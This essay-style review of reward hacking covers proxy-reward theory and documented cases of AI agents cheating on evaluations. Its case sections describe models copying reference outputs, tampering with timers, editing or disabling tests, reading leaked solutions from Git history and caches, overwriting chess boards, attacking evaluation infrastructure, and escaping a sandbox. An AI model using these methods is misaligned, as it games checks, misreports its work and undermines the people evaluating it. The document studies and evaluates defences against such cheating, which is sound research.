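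The model did all this by choosing words, which is what language models are meant to do. It's debatable whether this was reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) treats it as an example, but OpenAI's account doesn't use the term. The designers wanted playful language, and a goblin metaphor is playful, so the model arguably did what they intended but overdid it. The case is better evidence that a reward can favour something its designers never thought about than that a model will abandon its task.

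The model itself can be an even simpler judge. In the toy project *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained it on the ratings. In one of the 60 runs, the model learned to announce that it had written a well-structured draft worth full marks. Most runs drifted towards other odd habits, such as claims of feelings or word salad. The model was given no criteria for a good answer, so it hardly had a task to avoid.

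### When no proxy is safe

One might hope to avoid all this by choosing the proxy carefully. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how careful a designer would have to be. They consider an agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions form a hackable pair if the available policies include some π and π′ with

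J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

So a proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. If there are none, improving the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, though it may not raise it.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between three options:

| Option | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
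| D | 10 | 6 |

The true and proxy rewards both rank D first, B second and A last. If the agent has to commit to one option, the pair of rewards is unhackable. If it can also choose at random, the pair is hackable. An even mix of A and D has an average true reward of 5 and an average proxy reward of 3. Because the proxy reward greatly overvalues B, switching from this mix to B raises the proxy reward from 3 to 5 but lowers the true reward from 5 to 1.

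The designers would have to give B a proxy reward of exactly 0.6 to make the pair unhackable for every possible mix. That puts B's proxy reward in the same position between A and D as its true reward. Even 0.7 would be too high. An agent that chose D 11% of the time and A otherwise would have a true reward of 1.1 and a proxy reward of 0.66, so the proxy would still favour switching to B.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where the action probabilities can change slightly in every direction. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Average reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal true reward lie on flat surfaces, as do policies with equal proxy reward.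 Unless the two sets of surfaces are parallel, the policy can change in some direction that raises one reward and lowers the other.

Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't rule out hacking, because that set of policies also contains an open set. In the example, choosing D 90% of the time and A 10% of the time earns a true reward of 9 and a proxy reward of 5.4. Choosing D 80% of the time and B 20% of the time earns a true reward of 8.2 and a proxy reward of 5.8. The second policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and both policies are close to the proxy's maximum of 6.

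If the set of policies is finite and varied enough, however, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and still can't be hacked. With the three pure options, for example, a proxy could give B and D the same reward of 5, and no switch that raised the proxy reward would lower the true reward. Designers still have to choose the proxy carefully. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for only the attic is not, because the robot would then prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen.

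The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It does not strictly apply to a large neural network. The proof needs a set of policies that contains some policy and every policy close enough to it, and a network has too few parameters, relative to the number of situations it might face, to represent such a set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets without this property allow a safe proxy and others don't.

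They also say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example, an agent that fully maximised the proxy would always choose D, which is also the best option under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the proxy for A, B and D is not hackable, whatever the reference policy. The proxy in the three-answer example is hackable, because maximising it gives an average quality of 0.4, compared with 0.74 for ordinary sampling.

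### More capable agents on a flawed score

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied when a hackable reward leads to hacking, using four simulated environments. The agents controlled cars in highway traffic, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and used the true reward to measure the results.

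In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, it dropped abruptly at a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point. The researchers call these changes phase transitions.

In the highway example, cars on a ramp have to merge into traffic, and an agent controls some of the cars. The true reward includes a short average commute, which the proxy replaced with a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to brake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging slows ten cars to 20 metres per second. If one car stays stopped on the ramp and the other nine drive at 25, the average speed rises to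 22.5, but the tenth car never completes its commute. Both the simulator and the proxy's speed measurement worked correctly.

Pan and colleagues also increased three other things that make an agent more capable, each in one environment.

| What they increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | Roughly unchanged | Fell |
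| Accuracy of its information | COVID | Roughly unchanged | Fell slightly |

The traffic result is directly relevant to complaints about careless action spaces. The researchers rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, then reduced the step size. This gave the agent finer control of the accelerator, which a driver would normally want, and added no strange or forbidden actions. Yet the agent did worse on the true reward.

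The COVID experiment varied how many people took a test each day, with more tests giving the agent a better estimate of the number of infections. Its proxy counted infections and the severity of restrictions but ignored their political cost. Pan and colleagues also varied network size on a proxy that ignored this cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of an outbreak, and both intensive-care use and average restrictions stayed low.

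Whether that is a failure depends on how much one cares about political cost. The insulin case is similar. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the researchers counted this as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks still cost more overall. Many patients would happily pay more for the lower risk. Hardly anyone wants a car that never leaves the ramp, so the traffic cases are stronger evidence.

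In Riverraid, some agents did find a simulator bug that kept the plane from moving at all. The proxy rewarded them for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally did well on the true reward with this proxy, because flying for longer also earned points. This was the only simulator bug reported, and the five declines in true reward did not require one.

Pan and colleagues show that the same proxy in the same environment can be harmless for one agent and harmful for a more capable one. They planted these flaws on purpose, so their count doesn't show how often designers choose bad proxies by accident. But the proxies were not absurd, since in most of the cases they examined, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even in the behaviour of the agents that hacked.

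### Did the designers leave the judge exposed?

A defender of the deflationary view could reply that someone chose each of these graders. The people judging the claw had a poor view, OpenAI's reward gave goblins high scores, and the traffic researchers scored the wrong quantity. On this view, the grader is part of the set-up, so designers who leave a flaw in it have left an exploit exposed, just as they would by leaving an answer file readable.

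If the question is only whether the set-up allowed the hack (the possibility reading), this is true, as it is of every hack. The same holds for systems that take no actions in an environment. Rogero cites medical models that learned to recognise which hospital a chest scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia. These models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

The bug reading also requires that the judge failed to work as described. GenProg's scoring function failed in this way when it gave full marks even though the correct output was missing, and someone could have repaired it. The traffic proxy has no such fault, because it was supposed to report average speed and it did. A reward model is a less clear case, because its designers describe it as a predictor of human preferences that is sometimes wrong, and it still matches that description when it overrates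 a bad answer.

If every wrong score counted as a malfunction, the bug reading would become the possibility reading again. Calling an environment broken would also excuse very little, because Skalse and colleagues' result implies that almost every proxy would count as broken across a broad enough range of policies.

The foresight reading is more plausible, because designers could have anticipated some of these flaws. A second camera would have revealed what the claw was doing, and a traffic engineer might well have asked what happens to cars that never merge. With reward models, designers know in advance that errors exist but usually not where. In its audit, OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing answers with and without certain words, a method that worked because the researchers already knew which words to check. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a survey in which Casper and colleagues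 treat such weaknesses in human feedback as fundamental limitations rather than engineering defects.

The phase transitions limit the value of testing a weaker agent first. A designer who trained a small neural network on the traffic proxy would have seen cars merging normally. Pan and colleagues also built simple detectors that compared each new agent with a trusted one. Every detector they reported in detail did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks.

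The remedies differ as well. Stricter file permissions or a closed network connection would not have prevented the hacks involving the claw, the goblins or the cars on the ramp, since none of them used files or a network. Designers can instead collect fresh judgments and retrain the reward model as the agent changes, which fixed the endless Pong rallies. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for a language model that moves a total distance d from its starting point in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Under simplifying assumptions, the gold score improves by βd log k compared with a single round, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same gain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

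Designers can also optimise less. Gao and colleagues tried a common safeguard that penalises a model for moving away from its original outputs. They found that it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping at the right moment requires some measure of the true objective, and if designers had a reliable one that was easy to obtain, they could have used it as the reward.

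## What have language model agents exploited, and who left it open?

Most of the programs in the classic cases could only press game buttons or move joints, so any hack had to work through those actions. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post that accompanied a 2019 paper, distinguishes gaming a flawed reward function, as the boat in CoastRunners did, from tampering with the reward function itself. Its example of possible tampering involves a bug in some versions of Super Mario used for training. The right sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, and that code could in principle redefine the score. According to the post, tampering was beyond the reinforcement learning agents of the time in most environments.

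Small action spaces can make exploits hard to find. Suppose a bug needs 50 exact moves in a row, and an untrained agent picks each move at random from eight buttons. There are 8⁵⁰ possible sequences, about 10⁴⁵, so the agent would almost certainly never find the right one. But an agent with a command line can overwrite a score with one command if it knows which file holds the score and has permission to change it.

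Language model agents have a larger action space than earlier agents, and they also bring knowledge from training. A model trained on a lot of text about software can identify what a test file is for, so it doesn't have to try things at random. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a collection of cases from 2025, says that older systems found hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them. It suggests two causes: reinforcement learning may teach models to persist and to try unlikely solutions, and models from before 2024 could not have carried out many of these hacks even if they had been inclined to. Since action spaces and models changed together, the newer cases can't show how much each contributed to the hacking.

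NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done the most systematic review of these exploits and who left them open. Its staff used a language model to search old evaluation logs for cheating, and people checked every successful case it reported. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it is implemented. They divide it into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that gives the solution away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. Either kind can use an opening that designers granted or one they overlooked.

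### Answers left within reach

The way many coding benchmarks are built exposes them to solution contamination. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from public software projects that have since fixed them, and a project's Git history (a record of every change to the code) may include the fix. An agent that can read the later part of this history can look up the answer.

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27-billion-parameter models being trained on a mixture of coding and office tasks exploited solutions left in their environments. On SWE-bench Verified, models retrieved fixes from the Git history. In CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent adds a feature to an existing project, they recovered the finished feature from leftover copies in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early training run, they did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld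 attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

Together, these two percentages limit how often the model could have succeeded honestly. Of the rewarded attempts that the model learned from, 42.84% used a leaked copy. If a share p of attempts earned a reward, then 0.4284p of all attempts both used a leaked copy and earned a reward. That share cannot be more than 12.33%, so p is at most 28.8%, and honest solutions made up at most 16.5% of attempts. The tasks were also hard. Another model that the researchers used to screen them failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. This fits the earlier suggestion that agents rely on openings more when honest work rarely succeeds, though the researchers did not test that.

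These openings were overlooked despite an earlier warning. In November 2025, CAISI warned that Git histories and leftover solution files could give answers away, and credited other users of SWE-bench Verified, as well as OpenAI, with reporting such leaks. The first model that Zhang and colleagues trained, Qwen3.5-27B, came out in February 2026, so anyone setting up its training could have read the warning.

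A task builder who knows about the danger can still miss copies, because installing a software project automatically creates them in places the builder may never check. Zhang and colleagues eventually deleted the revealing history, the build files, the installed copies and the parallel source folders. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* describes this kind of work as plugging leaks by hand, and predicts that people will fail to keep up as models get better at searching. The leaks in *Maco-RL* don't settle whether this prediction is right, because they were of a familiar type and the researchers removed the ones they identified.

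CAISI made a similar mistake on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles from human competitions. In each puzzle, the agent must find a secret string called a flag. Someone had accidentally included the solution to one puzzle in a configuration file that agents could open, and CAISI noticed after agents had found it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports another oversight, in systems where one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions. Wahi ran these systems on commercial contracts, legal compliance and code quality. In one instance, agents read cached answer keys and passed 100% of the test cases, although their true capability was 68%. The test sets were small, with 9 to 100 cases, but repeat runs typically differed by only one case, far less than the 32-point gap.

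### Graders within reach

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several hacks by OpenAI's o3. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* quotes its account of a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, known as a kernel. The scoring program worked as follows:

1. It ran a reference solution on randomly generated test cases.
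2. It ran the agent's solution on the same cases and checked that the outputs matched.
3. It gave a higher score for a shorter running time.

o3 could read this scoring program. In one attempt, it wrote a kernel that returned a copy of the reference solution's output, and a comment in its code called this a "cheating route". The first version failed because of a programming error, which o3 corrected. It later also interfered with the time measurement so that it could set its recorded time to any value.

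Letting an agent read the scoring program is defensible, because the agent can then see exactly what the task requires. But a legitimate kernel doesn't need access to the reference answer or control of the clock. METR could have blocked both, so this opening counts as an oversight.

Sakana AI had the same problem with an agent designed to speed up kernels. Its checker ran the reference kernel first, which left the correct answer in the computer's memory. One supposedly optimised kernel reused that memory and did no calculation. Sakana missed this hack and a few others, which independent researchers found after the system was released. They found the hacks by examining the released kernels, so a careful review before release could probably have found them too.

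In an experiment by the research group Palisade, models had to beat a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position. Both models could change the game's files, which isn't necessary for playing chess. Palisade may have left the files open deliberately to see what the models would do, or it may have overlooked this access.

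Other graders were out of the agent's reach but checked too little. In CVE-Bench, an agent attacks a server with a known vulnerability and proves that the attack worked by causing a specified effect, such as making the server stop responding. In CAISI's private version of the benchmark, several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability, for instance by overwhelming the server with data. The grader correctly detected that the server had stopped responding, but its designers had assumed that only the intended attack would cause this. A computer security specialist could have told them that there were other ways to do it.

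In a case Wahi describes, one language model rated code from 1 to 5, and a second rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores based on expert judgments. The second model replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the first model wrote prose without any ratings, and the software that collected the ratings filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the empty instructions as an improvement.

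According to Wahi, nothing here was a bug in the ordinary sense, because every component behaved as specified. Many programmers would disagree and call software broken if it silently replaces missing ratings with a 3. The case resembles GenProg, whose scoring function gave full marks when the correct output was missing, except that here someone had chosen the default value. Either way, the designers could have prevented the exploit by rejecting any run with missing ratings.

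### Permissions that the work required

OpenAI saw a different kind of hack while training one of its reasoning models. In each task, the model had to edit a partly finished software project until all its tests passed. In one, it ran into an error involving Pandas, a widely used data analysis library. It wrote a local stand-in for Pandas to make the tests pass, then deleted 19 other files and replaced them with stand-ins too.

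Programmers write stand-ins for legitimate reasons, for example to test one part of a program before the rest is ready. An agent repairing a project also needs to create, change and delete files. OpenAI therefore gave the agent this access, and restricting it with file permissions would have made honest work much harder. The weakness was in the tests, which passed even though so much of the project consisted of stand-ins.

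Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the same permission. Anthropic gave it a program that fine-tunes (further trains) a model and asked it to make the program run efficiently on certain hardware. Claude made it seven times faster. When some further changes failed tests of the program's calculations, Claude wrote the expected values directly into the code. METR gave o1-preview a similar job, on condition that the program's behaviour stayed the same. After several failed attempts to speed it up, o1-preview made the program copy the reference model and add random noise, so that it looked as though training had taken place.

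CAISI reports a clear example from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug in which an assertion, a line that halts the program if some condition is false, failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. The model disabled the assertion instead, and its solution passed. To prevent this with permissions, CAISI would have had to stop the agent from editing the code it was supposed to repair.

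Internet access is the other common example of an opening that designers grant. CAISI allowed it on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software a project depends on. OpenAI's o3 used it to look up newer versions of the code, in which someone had already fixed the bug. Sometimes it looked on GitHub, a code-sharing website it didn't need to visit. Other times it used a package installer, the kind of tool CAISI had provided the access for, to download the library's latest version and read the fix there. Blocking every website except the package servers would have stopped only the first method. To stop the second, CAISI would also have had to restrict which versions the agents could install.

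The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents more dangerous access in its hacking evaluations, because the tools they need for attacking computers also work on machines other than the target. AISI sets the limits in a written scope and set of rules for each task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software in case it would reveal the answer. Some of the systems they attacked were the ones they were running on.

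### Attempts and successes

CAISI estimated how often a model solved a task by cheating. All the figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Type | Share of logs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
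| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (private version) | Caused the required effect by another route | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Pooling the models hides large differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks, for 2,490 runs in total. Only o3 succeeded by looking up newer code, which it did on two tasks, or 0.4% of its own runs and 0.08% of all runs. Only o4-mini succeeded by disabling checks or tailoring its code to the tests, which it did on five tasks, or 1% of its own runs and 0.2% of all runs. On Cybench, CAISI found three successful exploits by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the nine other models it lists.

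On CVE-Bench, five models managed to cheat, including GPT-4o, one of the less capable models in the audit, and the cheating was concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks. When several models exploit the same weakness in the same tasks, it is natural to look for a remedy in the tasks. On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, most models solved nothing by cheating, even though they worked on the same tasks as the models that did.

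Models attempted exploits much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models that CAISI names in its analysis of flag guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, and o4-mini had the most instances, with 8. These edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. In CVE-Bench, some models edited a local copy of the server software, presumably to weaken the real server, but the real server was unaffected.

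Not all of these attempts are equally suspicious. Guessing a password is normal in a hacking competition, and an honest fix sometimes requires changing the tests. The test edits that CAISI describes are harder to excuse, since they included changing the expected outputs and skipping tests that failed. METR also counted attempts, and found that o3 tried to reward hack in between 1% and 2% of all its runs on two sets of tasks, one for general autonomous work and one for AI research.

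AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat in some of its hacking evaluations. Its definition of cheating is narrower than CAISI's and covers only actions that are outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. AISI used a language model to check each run for cheating, and it treats the results as lower bounds. For the capability results it has published, people read the transcripts to look for cheating, and to the best of AISI's knowledge, none went undetected.

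AISI found no clear trend in the attempt rate as models became more capable. It concludes that the details of a model's training, including training meant to make it behave well, substantially affect cheating. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which larger networks often did worse on the true reward. Pan and colleagues changed one aspect of capability at a time and kept the reward the same, whereas AISI compared finished models that several developers had trained in different ways. Those differences in training could hide an effect of capability in AISI's data.

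The two studies also measured different things. AISI counted attempts, and a more capable model may succeed at cheating more often without attempting it more often. CAISI's logs contain weak evidence of this. GPT-5 found flags online more often than its predecessor o3, but the two models had only four successes in total.

It is difficult to tell whether a model knew it was cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time and often said they were allowed. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but others considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Clearer instructions might be enough for a model that misunderstood the rules, but would do little for one that had already recognised the action as cheating.

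The most extreme attempt in AISI's analysis occurred in an evaluation that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model had access to the open internet and, after persistent attempts to cheat, tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, which AISI credits to the secure design of its systems. The model did not manage to use any opening in those systems, so the case counts as an attempted exploit rather than a successful one.

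### A flaw that nobody knew about

Designers can narrow the access they give an agent, for example by letting it install packages and do nothing else online, but whatever remains reachable may have flaws of its own. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, models under test found a previously unknown flaw in a component that OpenAI had deliberately made reachable. The models then got out of their environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

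This is the strongest counterexample so far to the foresight reading, on which designers knew about each opening or should have known. Q\*bert's endless points and Thompson's chip also relied on something designers apparently didn't know about, but nobody had built those environments to contain a capable attacker. A defender of that reading could reply that all complicated software has undiscovered flaws and that designers should plan for them. This is sensible security advice, but the fact that designers can always expect some flaw doesn't show that they could have found this one.

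### Which openings did the work need?

An opening counts as granted only if closing it would have made the task harder to do honestly. The results of this test for the main cases are below.

| What was open | Where | Did honest work need it? | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later Git history and leftover copies of the solution | SWE-bench Verified, CodeWorld | No | Overlooked |
| Solutions in configuration files or caches | Cybench, Wahi's systems | No | Overlooked |
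| Reference answers and the clock | METR's and Sakana's kernel tasks | No | Overlooked |
| A grader that checked only for an effect | CVE-Bench | No | Overlooked |
| The game's own files | Palisade's chess test | No | Overlooked or planted |
| Permission to edit the project's code | OpenAI's training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini | Yes | Granted |
| Access to packages online | SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Granted |
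| Access to other websites | SWE-bench Verified | No | Overlooked |
| Tools for attacking computers | AISI's hacking evaluations | Yes | Granted |
| A flaw in a component that was reachable on purpose | OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation | The component, yes; the flaw, no | Unknown |

The deflationary view explains the overlooked openings well. The designers could have removed the leaked solutions and the control over the clock, since no honest agent needed either. The highest success rates for cheating in these sources also came from oversights. Models used leaked copies in 12.33% of attempts in CodeWorld, and cheating solved 4.8% of the CVE-Bench runs. The two kinds of cheating on SWE-bench Verified, which mostly relied on granted access, had rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, and because the CodeWorld figure comes from a training run that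 rewarded copying, which made it more likely.

The view that reward hacking depends on exploits designers left exposed is hard to apply when the exploit is the permission to edit code. Designers weren't careless to grant that permission, because an agent can't repair a program without it. One could still blame the tests for accepting a disabled assertion or a set of stand-ins, and better tests would have caught both. But tests are a proxy for a working program, and the earlier results on proxies give little reason to think designers could write tests that no capable agent could pass in an unintended way.

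## Does the hacking stop when the opening is closed?

In the cases so far, openings and hacks occur together, but in most of them nobody changed the opening to see what would happen. An experiment can change the opening while keeping the model and the task the same. If hacking mainly reflects careless set-ups, the model should work honestly once the openings are closed. If it mainly reflects the model's own tendencies, the model should keep trying the closed openings or look for others.

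Closing the opening should reduce successful hacks under either view, so a lower success rate can't distinguish between them. It is more useful to know whether the model still tries to hack, whether it switches to a different opening, and what happens to its honest results.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Counting hacks usually means reading transcripts and making a judgment about each one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by building coding tasks that an honest agent always fails. They took short programming puzzles from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

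- The one-off version changes a single expected answer. If a function should return 4 for some input, the altered test requires 5.
- The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so the same input has to produce both 4 and 5.

The instructions in the main experiments were to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was flawed. An agent that obeys will fail, so any pass must come from a hack. For the bug repairs, the researchers also ran the known correct fix and an empty one against the altered tests, and discarded any task where either passed. This left 349 bug repairs and 103 puzzles in each version.

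GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. In some hacks, the models edited the tests. In others, they left the tests alone and wrote code that detected a particular test, changed its answer on the second call, or returned an object programmed to equal anything.

The researchers then changed the agents' access to the tests in the bug repairs. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and blocked editing. The read-only setting was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, because the Claude models did most of their cheating by editing tests. It did not stop special-casing or the other methods, and GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their hacks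 on the conflicting bug repairs.

Hiding tests probably hurts honest work because tests contain information that the task description leaves out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a benchmark of 731 harder programming tasks and found 141 whose main defect was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular name or output. Designers therefore often grant read access to tests deliberately, even though it leaves an opening.

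The near-zero result for hidden tests is also less informative than it looks. An agent can't write a special case for a test it has never seen. The benchmark counts only passes, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails is scored as honest.

The results with full access are better evidence about the models. The opening is always present and the agent can hardly miss it, so the first two factors in the hack rate (the chances that an opening is reachable and that the agent finds it) are both close to 1. GPT-5's 54% and 76% are therefore rough estimates of the third factor, the chance that the agent uses an opening it has found. They apply only to tasks where honest work can't succeed.

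### Four ways to harden the same tasks

Models can complete the tasks in Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* without cheating. The benchmark tests 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in a sandbox without network access. The tasks come in four families: preparing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. Every model got 40 task instances, 10 per family, plus 35 chains of up to seven linked steps. Counting each step separately, there are about 275 scored results per model.

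In one task, the agent has to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. In one run, o3 noticed a folder of the grader's data that contained the answers, and copied them in two commands. The standard version of the set-up imitates public benchmarks, many of which keep scoring scripts and spare files close to the agent's work. Thaman did not weaken it to encourage copying.

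A program flags exploits by applying fixed rules to a log of the agent's actions, whether or not the final answer is right. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and disagreed with the program on three runs, all of which it had flagged.

The benchmark includes four hardening measures, which Thaman tested separately and together.

| Hardening | What it changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
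| None | Nothing | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | Files get unpredictable names or a code that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader checks that the agent really did the earlier steps | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Spare files disappear from the agent's workspace | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The grader runs outside the sandbox and rejects badly formed answers | 3.8% |
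| All four | All of the above | 0.8% |

The full set of measures cut exploits by 88%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Honest agents evidently didn't need these openings, so the designers had overlooked them rather than deliberately provided them. For openings of this kind, the result strongly supports the view that better-built environments would remove most of the hacking.

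The separate results also suggest that agents did not always switch to another opening when one closed, at least in tasks with a 15-minute limit. If they had, each measure alone would have achieved little, and the four together would have achieved much more than the sum of their separate effects. But the separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the combination, so some exploits must have been vulnerable to more than one measure. Still, the best single measure left more than half of the exploits in place.

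It is harder to say how much the models' inclination to hack changed. The program flags some failed attempts, such as efforts to edit protected files, so the exploit rate includes some failures as well as successes. But an agent can't read the grader's spare files once they are gone, and the program doesn't count looking through folders as an exploit. An agent that looked for an answer file and found none would therefore appear honest.

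### Harder work with the same openings

Thaman also tried leaving the openings in place and making the tasks harder to solve honestly. The hard versions had 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more awkward inputs. A typical honest solution took 23 commands instead of 12.

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest of all the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks and a rate of 1.8% on the hard ones.

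The overall pattern is much better established than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.8%. If difficulty made no difference and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise only once in 8,192 tries, although the models are not fully independent because they worked on the same kinds of tasks. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 275 results on the hard tasks too, 1.8% is only five exploits. A five-to-zero split between two equal groups, in either direction, would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Thaman warns against drawing conclusions from the small increases of individual models.

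If the openings really were unchanged, the first factor stayed the same and the product of the other two rose by about two-thirds for o3. Agents may have become more willing to use shortcuts, or they may just have spent longer in the environment and come across more of them. The hard versions also added decoys and hidden checks, so difficulty was not quite the only change.

The results for chains suggest something similar. Exploit rates stayed low in chains of one or two linked steps and rose sharply in chains of five, the shortest to include a result the agent can't check for itself.

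In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern, with agents cheating more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Honest work never succeeds on these versions, so difficulty can't make honest work less promising. Difficulty can make cheating more laborious, since even a hack may require the agent to understand a large codebase. Both results fit the idea that agents compare the effort of honest work with the effort of the hack, an explanation Thaman also favours.

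### Telling the model not to cheat

Another way to test how much the hacking depends on the model is to leave every opening in place and change only the instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting puzzles. The strictest prompt included instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor code to the tests. GPT-5 cheated in 1% of tasks under that prompt and in up to 92% under looser ones. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33% with the strictest prompt.

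Both models cheated more than 85% of the time even under the second-loosest prompt, which didn't ask them to pass all the tests. The loosest prompt did ask for that, which arguably invited cheating because no honest program could do it. Wording had less effect on the conflicting bug repairs, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

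Instructions sometimes do almost nothing to reduce hacking. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR table in which models hacked one task 80% of the time under the original prompt. The rate stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when it asked models not to reward hack.

The broadest test of instructions comes from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles with secret flags. Each model tried each puzzle once under three prompts:

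- The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating.
- The standard prompt told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search online for the solution or read the flag from the surrounding infrastructure.
- The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

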